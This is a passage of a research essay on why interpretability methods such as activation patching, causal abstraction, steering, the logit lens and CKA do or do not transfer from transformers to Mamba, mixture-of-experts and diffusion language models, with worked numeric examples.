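With a million training examples, an average rise in loss of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72.

The method needs the loss, the weight gradients and the ability to change the weights, but it doesn't require the network to have any particular component. Lau and others applied it to networks made only of linear layers, where the correct value is known from theory, and also to convolutional image classifiers and transformer language models. A later refinement uses the same formula but varies only some of the weights, such as those of one attention head. This gives a value for that head, so the network must have attention heads.

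The coefficient is still weak evidence about which methods last, because its inventors tested it on several architectures from the start. Its link to the theory is also looser than the formula implies. The theory describes an ideal average over weights, but the estimates depend on the sampler's settings, and networks seldom stop training exactly at a minimum. Comparing the coefficient at two stages of training is therefore safer than relying on its absolute value.

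### What a theory adds

A theory can supply a test that is available wherever the method is used. The tangermeme software caught the unlisted layer in BPNet because Shapley values must sum to the change in the prediction, and the credits did not. A saliency map from a network with a broken layer would have looked like any other saliency map. The test has limits, since DeepSHAP's values of 6.75, 4.5 and −2.25 also pass it.

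A theory also gives a method's output a definition that doesn't depend on the network. In the transformer that gives the same score to "great" and "great great great", occlusion gives each of the three copies a relevance of 0. Shapley values give each copy a third of the credit, if we take an empty text as the baseline. This correctly describes how the credit divides, and it would be correct for a recurrent model with the same outputs, but it doesn't predict the effect of deleting one copy.

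As with occlusion, the researcher must still decide how to represent an absent feature, and theory gives little help. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that takes a person's sex as an input. With a baseline of zero, being male gets a credit of 0 if the data encode male as 0 and −10 if they encode it as 1, though the two models make identical predictions. Researchers who replace absent features with typical values must also decide whether those values should fit the features still present. They usually ignore the relationship between the two, which can give the model combinations of features that never occur. If they choose values that fit, they instead spread credit to correlated features that the model ignores.

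Bordt and colleagues conclude that Shapley values still lack a clear interpretation despite their axioms. Different attribution methods claim to measure which features are important but give very different answers, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and others compared six such methods and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Bordt and colleagues contrast attribution methods with counterfactual explanations, which find the smallest change to an input that would alter the prediction. Counterfactual explanations involve hardly any theory, but it is clear which question they answer.

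## Grounding in causal theory as a rival explanation

Another rival to the access explanation is that methods carried across architectures when they worked by intervention, because the theory of cause and effect does not depend on a system's design. One can ask what would have happened if something had been different, the question behind counterfactual explanations, about a transformer, a recurrent network, a processor or a brain. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that any program or algorithm can be represented as a causal model, so a neural network of any design can be too.

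### Activation patching and causal mediation

Activation patching is the main way to intervene inside a network. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining such tools to non-experts, illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt for comparison. Finally, the researcher repeats the Colosseum run, replacing one activation with its saved counterpart. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

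In a toy network, the input x reaches the output by two routes. One passes through a unit m = 2x, and the other is a bypass that carries x unchanged, much as the residual stream carries information around each block. The output is y = ReLU(m + x − 4). The clean input is x = 3 and the corrupted input is x = 1.

| Run | x on the bypass | m | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Corrupted | 1 | 2 | 0 |
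| Corrupted, with the clean m | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Clean, with the corrupted m | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Inserting the clean m into the corrupted run (denoising) restores 3 of the 5 points that separate the two runs. Inserting the corrupted m into the clean run (noising) removes 4 of them, so the two procedures give different estimates of how much the same unit matters.

Statisticians use causal mediation analysis to estimate how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. For example, they can estimate how much of a drug's effect on heart attacks comes from lowering blood pressure. Vig and others applied the method to language models in 2020 to study gender bias. The treatment was a small change to the prompt, and the mediators were parts of the network such as attention heads.

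Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derived activation patching again from this theory. They showed that denoising measures the effect that passes through the component alone, while noising also includes an interaction between the component and its bypass:

interaction = clean output − output with only m clean − output with only the bypass clean + corrupted output

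In the toy network this is 5 − 3 − 1 + 0 = 1, the difference between 4 and 3. It arises because the rectifier acts on the sum of m and the bypass. In a transformer, the residual stream gives every component a bypass, so interactions are possible everywhere.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by both measures. When the clean and corrupted prompts differed by a single word, as in a test of subject–verb agreement, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996. On a task with less similar prompts, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was only 0.15. Vig and others had seen little interaction, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute this to Vig's group changing just one pronoun.

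This theory doesn't refer to attention or transformers, which supports the rival explanation. The formulas apply unchanged to Mamba, whose residual stream also provides bypasses.

### When a network implements a simpler algorithm

Patching shows that a component matters, but researchers usually want to know what algorithm the network follows. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines what it means for an algorithm to describe a network correctly. It treats both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. The network has a very large number of variables, while the algorithm has only a few. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value.

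To compare them, the researcher assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of variables in the network, and specifies a function that translates the group's values into a value of the algorithm's variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening and translating can happen in either order:

translate(result of intervention i in the network) = result of translate(i) in the algorithm

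This must hold for every intervention that has a counterpart in the algorithm.

Networks A and B from the earlier example compute the same function, and both can be described by an algorithm that computes D = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and then outputs 6D. In A, D corresponds to the single hidden unit. In B, we might assign D to the first hidden unit, b₁, which always equals 2D. We can test this by running B on (5, 1), where b₁ is 8, and inserting that value into the run on (3, 1). The algorithm predicts 6 × 4 = 24, but the network outputs 2 × 8 + 2 × 2 = 20. Assigning D to both hidden units together passes the test, because inserting both of their values from the run on (5, 1) gives 24.

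Geiger and colleagues call such a swap an interchange intervention. The algorithm rarely matches a real network perfectly, so they measure how well it approximates the network by the accuracy of its predictions over many swaps.

The theory is very general. Researchers have used it to analyse weather patterns and human brains, and Geiger and colleagues use it to describe activation patching, steering, sparse autoencoders, LIME and integrated gradients. Because it covers nearly every method, it cannot by itself explain why only some of them transferred. Calling every explanation a statistic had the same weakness.

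### Finding and editing facts in Mamba

A better test is what happened when researchers took causal methods outside transformers. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, studied Mamba-2.8b alongside Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. For a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", they saved the activations from a clean run, then replaced Jordan with Pelé so that the model answered "soccer" instead of "basketball". They restored saved activations in the corrupted run and measured the indirect effect

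IE = (p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

where each p is the probability of "basketball". The same formula applied to the toy network's outputs gives 3/5 = 0.6 for m.

Across 400 facts, restoring Mamba's residual stream had large average effects in the early to middle layers at the last token of the subject's name and in the later layers at the last token of the prompt. Earlier work had found the same pattern in GPT models.

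The parts within each block matched less well. In the transformer, the feed-forward layers mattered at the subject's name but not at the end of the prompt, and no part of a Mamba block showed this pattern. The output of the state-space step mattered only at the end of the prompt, as attention does in GPT models.

Sharma and colleagues then tried to change facts with rank-one model editing (ROME), which treats a weight matrix W as a memory. Given an activation k for the subject and a vector v that leads the model to the new answer, ROME adds a small matrix Δ such that (W + Δ)k ≈ v. In transformers, W belongs to a feed-forward layer. Mamba has no such layer, so they tried three matrices in each Mamba block: one that feeds the state-space path, one that feeds the gate and one that produces the block's output. They tested 2,000 facts, scoring whether the new answer became more likely than the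 old one, whether the edit still held when the prompt was rephrased and whether neighbouring facts stayed the same.

Editing any of the three matrices could score well in a range of early to middle layers. Patching had seemed to favour the gate matrix, because the gate's effects were concentrated at the subject's name. Edits to the gate matrix often worked but became suddenly less reliable at some middle layers, and edits to the output matrix gave the best results. Patching had therefore indicated roughly which of Mamba's layers to edit, but not which matrix. Earlier work on transformers had also found that the places patching identifies are not always the best places to edit.

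Attention knock-out was the method that proved hard to apply to Mamba. In a transformer, a researcher can test whether token q uses information from an earlier token k by removing one entry from an attention pattern. In Mamba, the researcher can instead subtract the corresponding contribution from k to q, which the hidden attention matrix gives. But each Mamba block first applies a small convolution that mixes each token with the three before it, so information about k also reaches q through the three tokens after k. A non-linear function after the convolution makes this leak hard to calculate. After the subtraction, Mamba could often still use information from token k.

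Sharma and colleagues settled for a blunter intervention, replacing token k's input to the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens. This blocks token k's information from reaching any later token by that path. The flow of information on 700 facts looked similar to that in GPT models. But they could not make strong claims about the special role of the final token, because the intervention also affected every token between k and the end.

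### A name-tracking circuit in Mamba

A circuit is a part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. One well-studied behaviour is indirect object identification. For example, if a text introduces three friends, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, and breaks off as Lauren and Isaac are giving a necklace to someone, the model should predict "Lucas". *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes how GPT-2 small does this partly with attention heads that attend to the earlier names and copy the right one.

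Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, looked for the circuit in a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers, which completed about 96% of indirect object identification sentences correctly. They patched each layer's input at each token, using prompts with one name changed. Patching layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects.

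To find where information moves between tokens, they blocked this movement in every layer, then restored it one layer at a time, always choosing the layer that improved accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Every resulting set of restored layers included layers 15 and 39, but 82% of the sets did not include layer 0. Layer 0 seems to matter mainly for processing each token in place.

They also patched the convolution in layer 39 piece by piece and found that it moves each name one token forward before the recurrent state stores it. They do not know why it does this.

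Their best evidence comes from an attempt to control the model's output. For each name, they averaged the activations entering layer 39's state-space step. Then, in a new sentence, they subtracted the average for the original name and added the average for another. The model switched to the intended name more than 95% of the time. Swaps worked across the first three name positions but much less well between these and the two positions where names are repeated. The experiment therefore supports a fairly specific claim about how layer 39 represents names, beyond showing that the layer matters.

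Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also adapted an automated search, edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every possible patch between layers at once. After a second search pruned the result further, the remaining circuit was 88% accurate on new sentences. The study covers one small model and four sentence templates, and they describe the circuit as only partly understood. Still, the procedures transferred, although the list of places to intervene had to change to include the convolution, the input to the state-space step and the recurrent state.

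### Two sets of heads for one effect

An intervention can run correctly and still mislead researchers about where a computation happens. Mamba's update parameter Δ is unusually large at boundary tokens such as newlines and the start-of-text marker. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, call this the state sink and tried to locate it in Mamba-2, which divides each layer's channels into groups, also called heads, with one Δ per group.

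In a model with 2.7 billion parameters, they selected the heads whose Δ responded specifically to the opening marker. These 254 heads made up about 5% of the total. Silencing them raised the loss on the first eight tokens by 1.70 nats more than silencing equally many random heads. (A rise of one nat divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 2.7.)

Jiang and Zhang then selected 254 heads by a different criterion, highest activation. Only 13 heads were in both sets, yet silencing the new set raised the loss by 2.40 nats. A researcher who had found either set alone could have reported it as the part of the model that handles the start of a text.

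The 13 shared heads do not account for the whole effect. The rest of the original set still raised the loss by 0.82 nats, while the rest of the new set had no clear effect. In a smaller Mamba-2 model, only the rest of the new set raised the loss. Non-uniqueness also occurs in GPT-2 small, which has backup heads that do little for indirect object identification until researchers disable the heads that normally copy the name.

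Changing Δ in the selected Mamba-2 heads moved the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the heads' output moved it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The signal that identified the heads was therefore not how they affected the output. In Mamba-1, changing Δ had large effects on the first few tokens, but the two experiments are not equivalent. Setting Δ to zero in Mamba-1 removes the whole quantity, whereas in Mamba-2 it removes only the input-dependent part and leaves a learned offset. Some of the apparent difference between the architectures may come from the different interventions.

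### Function vectors in six models

The choice of unit also affects comparisons between architectures. A function vector is an attention head's average output over many prompts that demonstrate a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding the vectors from the right heads can make a model perform the task without demonstrations.

In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) looked for these vectors in six models with roughly a billion parameters each: two transformers, Mamba, Mamba-2 and two hybrids that combine attention with state-space layers. They used 33 datasets: 17 required recalling information learned in training, and 16 required understanding a passage.

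To rank the heads, they gave the model misleading demonstrations, replaced one head's output at a time with its average for the task, and measured how much the correct answer's score rose. They then added the top-ranked heads' vectors to prompts with no demonstrations. In a separate test, they replaced those heads' outputs with an overall average.

Adding the vectors improved recall in the transformers and Mamba. In the hybrids, most of the benefit came from the attention heads. Adding them had little effect on Mamba-2, but replacing the outputs of its top-ranked heads hurt it about as much as it hurt the other models. On the passage tasks, adding the vectors helped less and gave erratic results in most models. Wang, Tse and Zhu conclude that Mamba-2 does not rely on function vectors to retrieve a task. They suggest that its individual heads may be too small to hold one.

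The result also depends on what counts as a head. They treated the heads of state-space layers as analogous to attention heads, and because the original Mamba's layers aren't divided into heads, they counted each layer as one head. Intervening on one head therefore changed a whole layer's state-space output in Mamba but only a small part of it in Mamba-2. Mamba also had so few heads that the top 2% contained none. The difference between the two Mambas may reflect the size of their heads as much as the mechanism.

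### Which variables to change

Causal theory defines the effect of changing a variable but does not determine which variables to change. In network B, the algorithm's variable D corresponds to both hidden units together, not to b₁ alone, and only an experiment that tests the right candidates reveals this. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a result by Méloux and others that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

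The candidate variables depend on the architecture. Transformers have attention heads and feed-forward units, while researchers studying Mamba often have to construct their own variables. Mohan and colleagues, whose steering experiments relied on Δ, first built what they call activation subspaces. They scored each token's importance with Mamba's hidden attention matrix, then summed the hidden states weighted by those scores. Causal theory gives no reason to choose this sum over another.

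The theory also leaves open what to hold fixed, as mixture-of-experts models show. Suppose a layer's router sends values below 5 to expert P, which adds 2, and all other values to expert Q, which subtracts 3. The layer normally receives a value of 4, but a patch in an earlier layer raises it to 6. The layer then outputs 8 if the router's original choice of P is held fixed, and 3 if the router chooses again.

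| Run | Value entering the layer | Expert | Output | Effect of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 4 | P | 6 | |
| Patch, router free | 6 | Q | 3 | −3 |
| Patch, router held to P | 6 | P | 8 | +2 |

Both effects are correct answers to causal questions. The patch's effect is −3 when the model runs normally, while the patched value contributes +2 if the later computation stays the same. A gradient at the original input also gives +2, because it describes changes too small to make the router switch.

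Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured how much this matters in two large models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma4. They replaced selected experts in up to three layers and used gradients and second derivatives to predict how the gap between two answers' scores would change. When the selection of experts in later layers could change, the average error was 0.0553 on Qwen3.6 and 0.1215 on Gemma4. Holding that selection fixed reduced the error to 0.00025 and 0.0014, respectively. Sampling 20 derivatives along the way instead of 5 barely helped.

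When later expert choices were fixed, the patches' effects kept 91% to 93% of their average size, so rerouting usually changes the result less drastically than in the example. But rerouting accounts for nearly all of the prediction error. Xu and colleagues built a predictor that cut this error by 22% to 63% across the models and question sets by estimating the effect of expert switches. The predictor currently takes more computation than running the patches.

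Researchers who run the patches directly avoid the prediction error but still have to choose between the two questions. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, held routing fixed. They corrupted the subject of a factual prompt and restored parts of the clean run. In Qwen3-30B, one expert in layer 44 accounted on average for about half of the whole layer's recovery. In Mixtral, the expert they had singled out did no better than the other active expert in its layer, but the pair chosen by the router did better on average than other pairs. They acknowledge that the results describe how much each expert contributes under the observed routing, not what would happen if the router could choose a replacement.

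The router is easy to disturb. In *RouteVerify* (2026), replacing the router's scores with those from another example changed the selected experts in 49, 63 and 61 of 64 cases for three models.

### Where the two explanations come apart

Methods that intervene on activations require the ability to change them, which is a fairly general access requirement. Causal grounding and access therefore usually predict the same outcome. Patching the residual stream, steering it and blanking out part of an input all test the effect of a change, and none of them requires attention heads or filters. Researchers have used all three on more than one architecture.

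The two explanations differ on methods that only read activations. Probes, the tuned lens and CKA change nothing inside the network, and they proved portable. Their access requirements explain this, but causal theory does not. The causal explanation could be limited to methods that intervene, but it would then explain only part of the portability record.

Attention knock-out is more direct evidence, because Sharma and colleagues tried it on the same Mamba model as residual-stream patching. Both methods test causal effects, and it makes sense to test whether one token uses information from another in Mamba, as knock-out does. Patching worked with its formula unchanged, but knock-out did not, because it assumes that a single removable entry carries the information between two tokens, and Mamba's convolution spreads that information over several. Since the two methods have the same theoretical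 basis, the structural assumption explains the different results.

Causal theory still gave researchers a standard for judging adapted methods, which access requirements could not provide. Sharma and colleagues could tell that their subtraction had failed because Mamba still referred to the token that the subtraction should have removed, and they knew what a replacement had to block. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could test their claim about layer 39 by predicting the effect of swapping names. Researchers could have predicted from access requirements only that these experiments could run. They could not have predicted that two nearly separate sets of heads could produce the same effect, or that a patch's effect in a mixture-of-experts model depends on whether the router is free to change its routing. Researchers discovered both problems through further interventions.

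A well-defined intervention teaches little if it targets an uninformative part, as when removing a single transistor from a microprocessor. Access requirements and structural assumptions explain better than causal theory where a method can run. Causal theory is more helpful for establishing whether the results are true, provided that researchers have chosen sensible variables, which still requires knowing the particular architecture.

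## Continuity between architectures and the choices of researchers as explanations

The tuned lens worked on Mamba partly because Mamba's designers had kept pre-norm residual blocks, which Paulo and colleagues identified as the one transformer feature that the lens depends on. If the designers had dropped those blocks, the lens would have failed even though its access requirement was the same. Portability may therefore depend not only on the methods but also on what engineers kept from one architecture to the next, what networks learn, or which methods researchers tried to move.

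### What successive architectures kept

The historical record only partly supports the third premise of the access explanation, that each new architecture replaced components but kept supplying outputs, gradients and activations.

| What the network supplies | Early convolutional networks | LSTM language models | GPT-style transformers | Mamba | Masked diffusion language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
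| Gradients and layer activations | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Residual stream | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Attention heads | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Scores for the next token | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Each prediction from a single run of the network | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Transformers, Mamba and diffusion models all have gradients and activations. They also share the residual stream, even though it is a particular wiring choice. Mamba has no attention heads, while most diffusion language models have them but lack next-token scores.

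According to the continuity explanation, a method is portable if the next architecture happens to keep what the method uses, and its inventors cannot know this in advance. For example, the researchers who developed steering vectors for transformers did not choose the residual stream because they expected it to outlast attention.

Still, designers have stronger reasons to keep some things than others. Outputs and gradients are close to indispensable. Designers keep the residual stream because very deep networks are hard to train without it, but they keep attention heads only while nothing that takes less compute works as well. Suppose, with invented figures, that a change of architecture keeps gradients 95% of the time, the residual stream 80% of the time and attention heads 50% of the time. A method that needs only gradients is then more likely to carry over than one that needs the gradient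 at each head. The access explanation is a claim about these probabilities, while the continuity explanation describes what designers actually kept.

There have been too few architecture changes to estimate how likely a method is to survive one. If the chance is 80% per change, a method survives three changes in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and if it is 95%, 86% of the time. Surviving three changes therefore does little to distinguish between these two rates.

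### A break in how models produce text

Diffusion language models are the best recent test, because they don't generate text by predicting the next token. In training, a masked diffusion model learns to restore a random share of hidden tokens in each text. To generate text, it starts with a row of mask tokens, predicts all the hidden tokens at once, keeps some of its predictions, masks the rest again and repeats. The network processes every position at each denoising step, so with 64 steps, each position has 64 activations at every layer.

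Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, studied four diffusion language models with familiar network designs. Two use the GPT-2 design, one the LLaMA design and one the Qwen2 design. The main change to the networks is that each token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Diffusion models differ from ordinary language models mostly in the loop that runs the network, so researchers can use them to test assumptions that a list of access requirements would leave out.

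Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens at each layer and denoising step and counted how often the decoded token matched the model's final token. Their "raw" lens multiplies the residual stream directly by the unembedding matrix. A second version also uses the noise level, which is roughly the share of tokens still masked.

| Model | Size | Best agreement, raw lens | Best agreement, lens given the noise level |
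|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 124 million parameters | 8% | 87% |
| SEDD | 124 million | 72% | 86% |
| Dream | 7 billion | 93% | not applicable |
| LLaDA | 8 billion | 100% | not applicable |

MDLM and SEDD rescale the residual stream before unembedding by an amount that depends on the noise level, and the raw lens skips that step. The original logit lens already included the final rescaling, so a lens that includes this step is arguably the old formula applied in full. Anyone who can run the model knows the noise level, so adding the step required no deeper access.

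These peak figures overstate how well the lens works. At the last layer it nearly reproduces the model's own output, and at positions the model has already filled in, the answer is in the input. At positions that were still masked, agreement in MDLM's last block rose from 3.6% at the first step to 53.1% at the final one.

### Features and steering over many steps

Researchers had to make new decisions to apply sparse autoencoders to diffusion models. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, trained autoencoders on Dream and LLaDA and on two autoregressive models of matching size, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. Activations in the diffusion models could come from masked or unmasked positions, so they trained one autoencoder on each kind. They also had to decide when and where to steer. They added the chosen feature's direction at each of 30 denoising steps, to all positions in Dream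 and only to the masked ones in LLaDA.

Their steering score adds the gain in the target concept to 0.3 times the relative fall in perplexity (how surprising the text is to a language model). In Dream's deepest tested layer, the concept gain was 0.33 and perplexity fell by 18%, giving a score of 0.33 + 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.38. Qwen scored −0.02 at the same layer. At layer 14, Qwen scored higher, at 0.14 against 0.11 for the better of Dream's two autoencoders. The comparison isn't quite even, because Dream, the diffusion model, received the same steering 30 times at each position.

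A standard check on an autoencoder's quality is to replace the real activations with its reconstruction, which normally makes a language model slightly worse. The method ran and gave its usual output on the diffusion models, but the replacement sometimes lowered the loss in their early layers.

Zhou and colleagues found that steering with constant strength wastes effort and damages the text, because models settle different attributes at different times. In MDLM, half of the growth in features for topic had happened 2% of the way through denoising, while sentiment took 23%. Dream settled everything in the last quarter. They therefore divided denoising into eight blocks and set the steering strength in each block to

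w(b) = growth in block b / growth in the block with the most growth

If 60% of the growth in an attribute's features occurs in one block, 30% in the next and 10% in a third, the weights are 1, 0.5 and about 0.17. This schedule improved fluency over constant steering, as judged by another language model, in all twelve combinations of model and attribute. Perplexity got worse for LLaDA, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to repetitive text that distorts the measure.

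*TRACESTEER* (2026) goes further and replaces the fixed vector with a new one at every step, which a small trained module builds from the model's previous draft and its current activations. This is still steering in the sense that it adds a vector to the activations, but it keeps little of the original method, which took the difference between the averages of two sets of activations.

MDLM and SEDD also show that a shared architecture doesn't guarantee similar findings, including which layers are best to steer. The two models have the same architecture, size and training data but were trained with different losses. In MDLM, steering sentiment worked best at layers 5 to 7, where the share of positive texts changed by 74 percentage points between the two extremes of steering. In SEDD, those layers gave a change of 39 points, while layers 8 to 10 gave 91. The similarity between the two models'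 autoencoder features averaged 0.08, compared with 0.23 between MDLM and Dream, which has a different architecture and 56 times as many parameters but the same type of loss. Some of the difference between MDLM and SEDD may come from their random starting points, which also lowered the match between two copies of Pythia.

### Masks, attribution and attention heads

Sharma and colleagues found facts in Mamba with causal tracing, a kind of patching in which the researcher corrupts the prompt and restores saved activations. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a version of the procedure that measures the prediction at a masked position instead of the next token, and corrupts words with the mask token instead of random noise.

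The second change may be an improvement, because ordinary language models have no good stand-in for a missing word. A masked diffusion model is trained on masks in nearly every example, so a mask is a natural stand-in. The new design removed a difficulty unrelated to access, as vision transformers did with missing patches.

The tracing results also resembled earlier ones. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared four models and found that two places were important in all of them: early to middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token, and upper-layer attention at the answer position, although recall was more spread out in the diffusion models.

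Integrated gradients needed an extra index. Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, compute, for layer ℓ and denoising step t,

(a − a′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂a (a′ + α(a − a′)) dα

Here a is the layer's activations with the prompt present, a′ is its activations with the prompt masked, and F is the total log probability of the reply's tokens at that step. If F is −2 with the prompt and −9 without it, the token scores sum to 7. At each layer and step, this is ordinary integrated gradients applied to the rest of the network, so its guarantees, including implementation invariance, still hold.

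The theory gives no rule for choosing which layers and steps to examine. Aswal and Hudelot's model, DiffuGPT-M, has 24 layers and ran for 64 steps, so a complete analysis of one reply would produce 1,536 maps. They used such maps to test a guess about a word-sense task in which the model was biased towards "yes", namely that "yes" and "no" answers draw on the prompt at different depths. For both answers, the use of the prompt centred just above layer 7, which counted against the guess. They recommend the method as a first check before interventions because it takes little computation.

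Other assumptions failed. Versions of class activation mapping for language models assume that each output token depends on the tokens before it. This assumption does not directly apply to the diffusion models in *Diffusion-CAM* (2026), which answer questions about images.

Attention heads, however, could still be studied. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), researchers ran circuit analysis on Dream and DiffuLLaMA and decoded individual heads with the logit lens. Several late heads decoded to lists of first names, such as "Christina", "Jessica" and "Crystal".

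Reading a named attention head requires the deepest access in the usual ordering, yet this method carried over to diffusion models because their designers kept the heads. Methods that use the next-token score need only an output, but researchers had to redefine them for diffusion models. Continuity between architectures predicts this result, while a simple ranking of methods by depth of access predicts the opposite.

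### Reading the state between steps

DiffusionGemma, Google DeepMind's diffusion version of Gemma 4, passes a human-readable draft and a vector for each position from one denoising step to the next. Each vector is an average of token embeddings, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. If the model gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 28%, the vector is mostly 0.7 times the embedding of "cat" plus 0.28 times that of "dog".

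*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* used the logit lens to restrict these vectors to tokens with a probability above 3%, and the model did as well on benchmarks as before. Even at the first steps, more than 85% of the remaining tokens were identical or similar in meaning to a word that ended up at or near that position. If these vectors count as readable, the longest stretch of unreadable serial computation falls from 28.6 to 1.1 times that of Gemma 4.

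Yet the lens did poorly on intermediate layers of the same model. It worked on the vectors between steps because the designers built them from token embeddings. The researchers warn that other architectures or training methods could make such states much harder to read, which is close to saying that portability is luck.

The model can also reason in an order that most methods do not account for. When asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told to answer before explaining, it first favoured 9, then filled in its explanation and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. A method that looks for the cause of a word only among earlier words would miss this. In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". A method that reads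 only final outputs would have missed this step because the final text contained no trace of it.

### Models behind an interface

Outsiders have only black-box access to many commercial models, including ones that are ordinary transformers with a residual stream and attention heads. Even with complete continuity between architectures, they cannot train probes on these models, steer them or compute saliency maps for them. Armstrong and colleagues note that transferring a steering direction has the same limit, because it requires the target model's activations.

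A method's access requirements do predict which methods remain usable in this case, namely occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP. However, the restriction comes from permission, and the architecture has not changed. The case therefore supports the idea that access determines which methods people can run, but it isn't evidence about whether new architectures keep the same quantities.

One workaround is to study an open model instead, and *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines when an open model can explain a closed one. Similar behavior is enough for questions about inputs and outputs, but questions about internal parts also require the two models to work in similar ways, as the example of networks A and B shows.

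### Whether networks learn the same things

Methods might also carry over between architectures because different networks trained on similar data come to represent the world in similar ways. On this view, a probe for sentiment works on a new model because every good language model represents sentiment, whatever its architecture.

The refusal directions that Armstrong and colleagues transferred between models are one test of this. Their eleven instruction-tuned models came from five families and ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and they also transferred directions for correct answers and sentiment. To fit the map between two models, they ran both on the same prompts and used a regression to predict the second model's activations from the first's. Their measure was

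recovery = (effect of the transferred direction − effect of none) / (effect of the target's own direction − effect of none)

If a model refuses 2% of harmless requests normally, 92% with its own refusal direction and 47% with a transferred one, recovery is (47 − 2)/(92 − 2), or 50%. Eleven models give 110 ordered pairs, but only 100 were usable for refusal because one model seldom refused.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correct answers, ARC | Correct answers, TruthfulQA |
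|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% |
| Ordinary questions from nine fields | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| Ordinary questions plus relevant prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% |

ARC is a set of science questions, and TruthfulQA is a set of questions about common misconceptions. Model family and size hardly mattered once the map had been fitted on relevant prompts. A direction from a model with 1 billion parameters recovered 101% of the refusal effect in a model with 70 billion, while random directions recovered at most 1%.

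A regression learns nothing about directions in which its data never vary, which explains the rise from 54% to 102%. Armstrong and colleagues turned this into a coverage score between 0 and 1. In a simplified case with two independent directions, the regression keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of each, where s is how much the prompts vary along the direction and λ is the penalty that keeps the regression's weights small. With λ = 1, a direction with s = 99 keeps 0.99 of its length and one with s = 1 keeps half. Adding prompts that vary along the second direction corrects this loss. For refusal, average recovery was 99% when coverage was at least 0.95 and 4% when it was below 0.8.

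This is strong evidence that the models share something usable, but transfer is less useful in practice for refusal. Building the direction in the target from the same 32 prompts recovered 97%, so transfer saved hardly any work. It saved more for correctness and sentiment, where the concept was harder to find in the target's own unlabelled activations.

Because all the models were transformers, the study cannot separate similarities they learned from those due to their shared architecture. There is some evidence from other models. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) found that a steering direction from a diffusion model did not reliably carry over to an ordinary language model.

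The results in *Convergence Without Understanding* are less favourable to convergence. The study used CKA to compare 16 language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. Similarity fell from 0.875 to 0.274 at the decision point, the layer where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly.

Three further results bear on why the similarity exists:

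- Untrained models were more alike than trained ones, at 0.864 against 0.612. Much of the similarity therefore comes from the wiring and not from learning, which favours continuity over convergence.
- Models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). If models were converging on an accurate picture of the world, one would expect the reverse. Mathematics was an exception.
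- A probe trained to detect correct answers in one model was 66% accurate on others, against 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information it used changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers, so the models shared information that they barely used.

The study's comparison of standard and grouped-query attention is weaker than it looks. It is based on deleting single heads in six small models, with 30 problems per model, so the 20% for grouped-query models amounts to six answers. It also counts two Qwen2.5 models and the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma as having standard attention, although their published designs share weights between heads. That leaves one model with standard attention, so the difference may have little to do with the attention type.

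The two studies contradict each other less than their headline numbers make it seem. CKA depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most, so two models can score low overall while a fitted map still translates a few directions accurately. Armstrong and colleagues also used their correctness direction only to pick out answers, not to change what the model wrote. A shared direction that models barely use would pass that test. Their refusal direction did change behaviour, so it is better evidence that models share a mechanism.

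### What researchers tried to move

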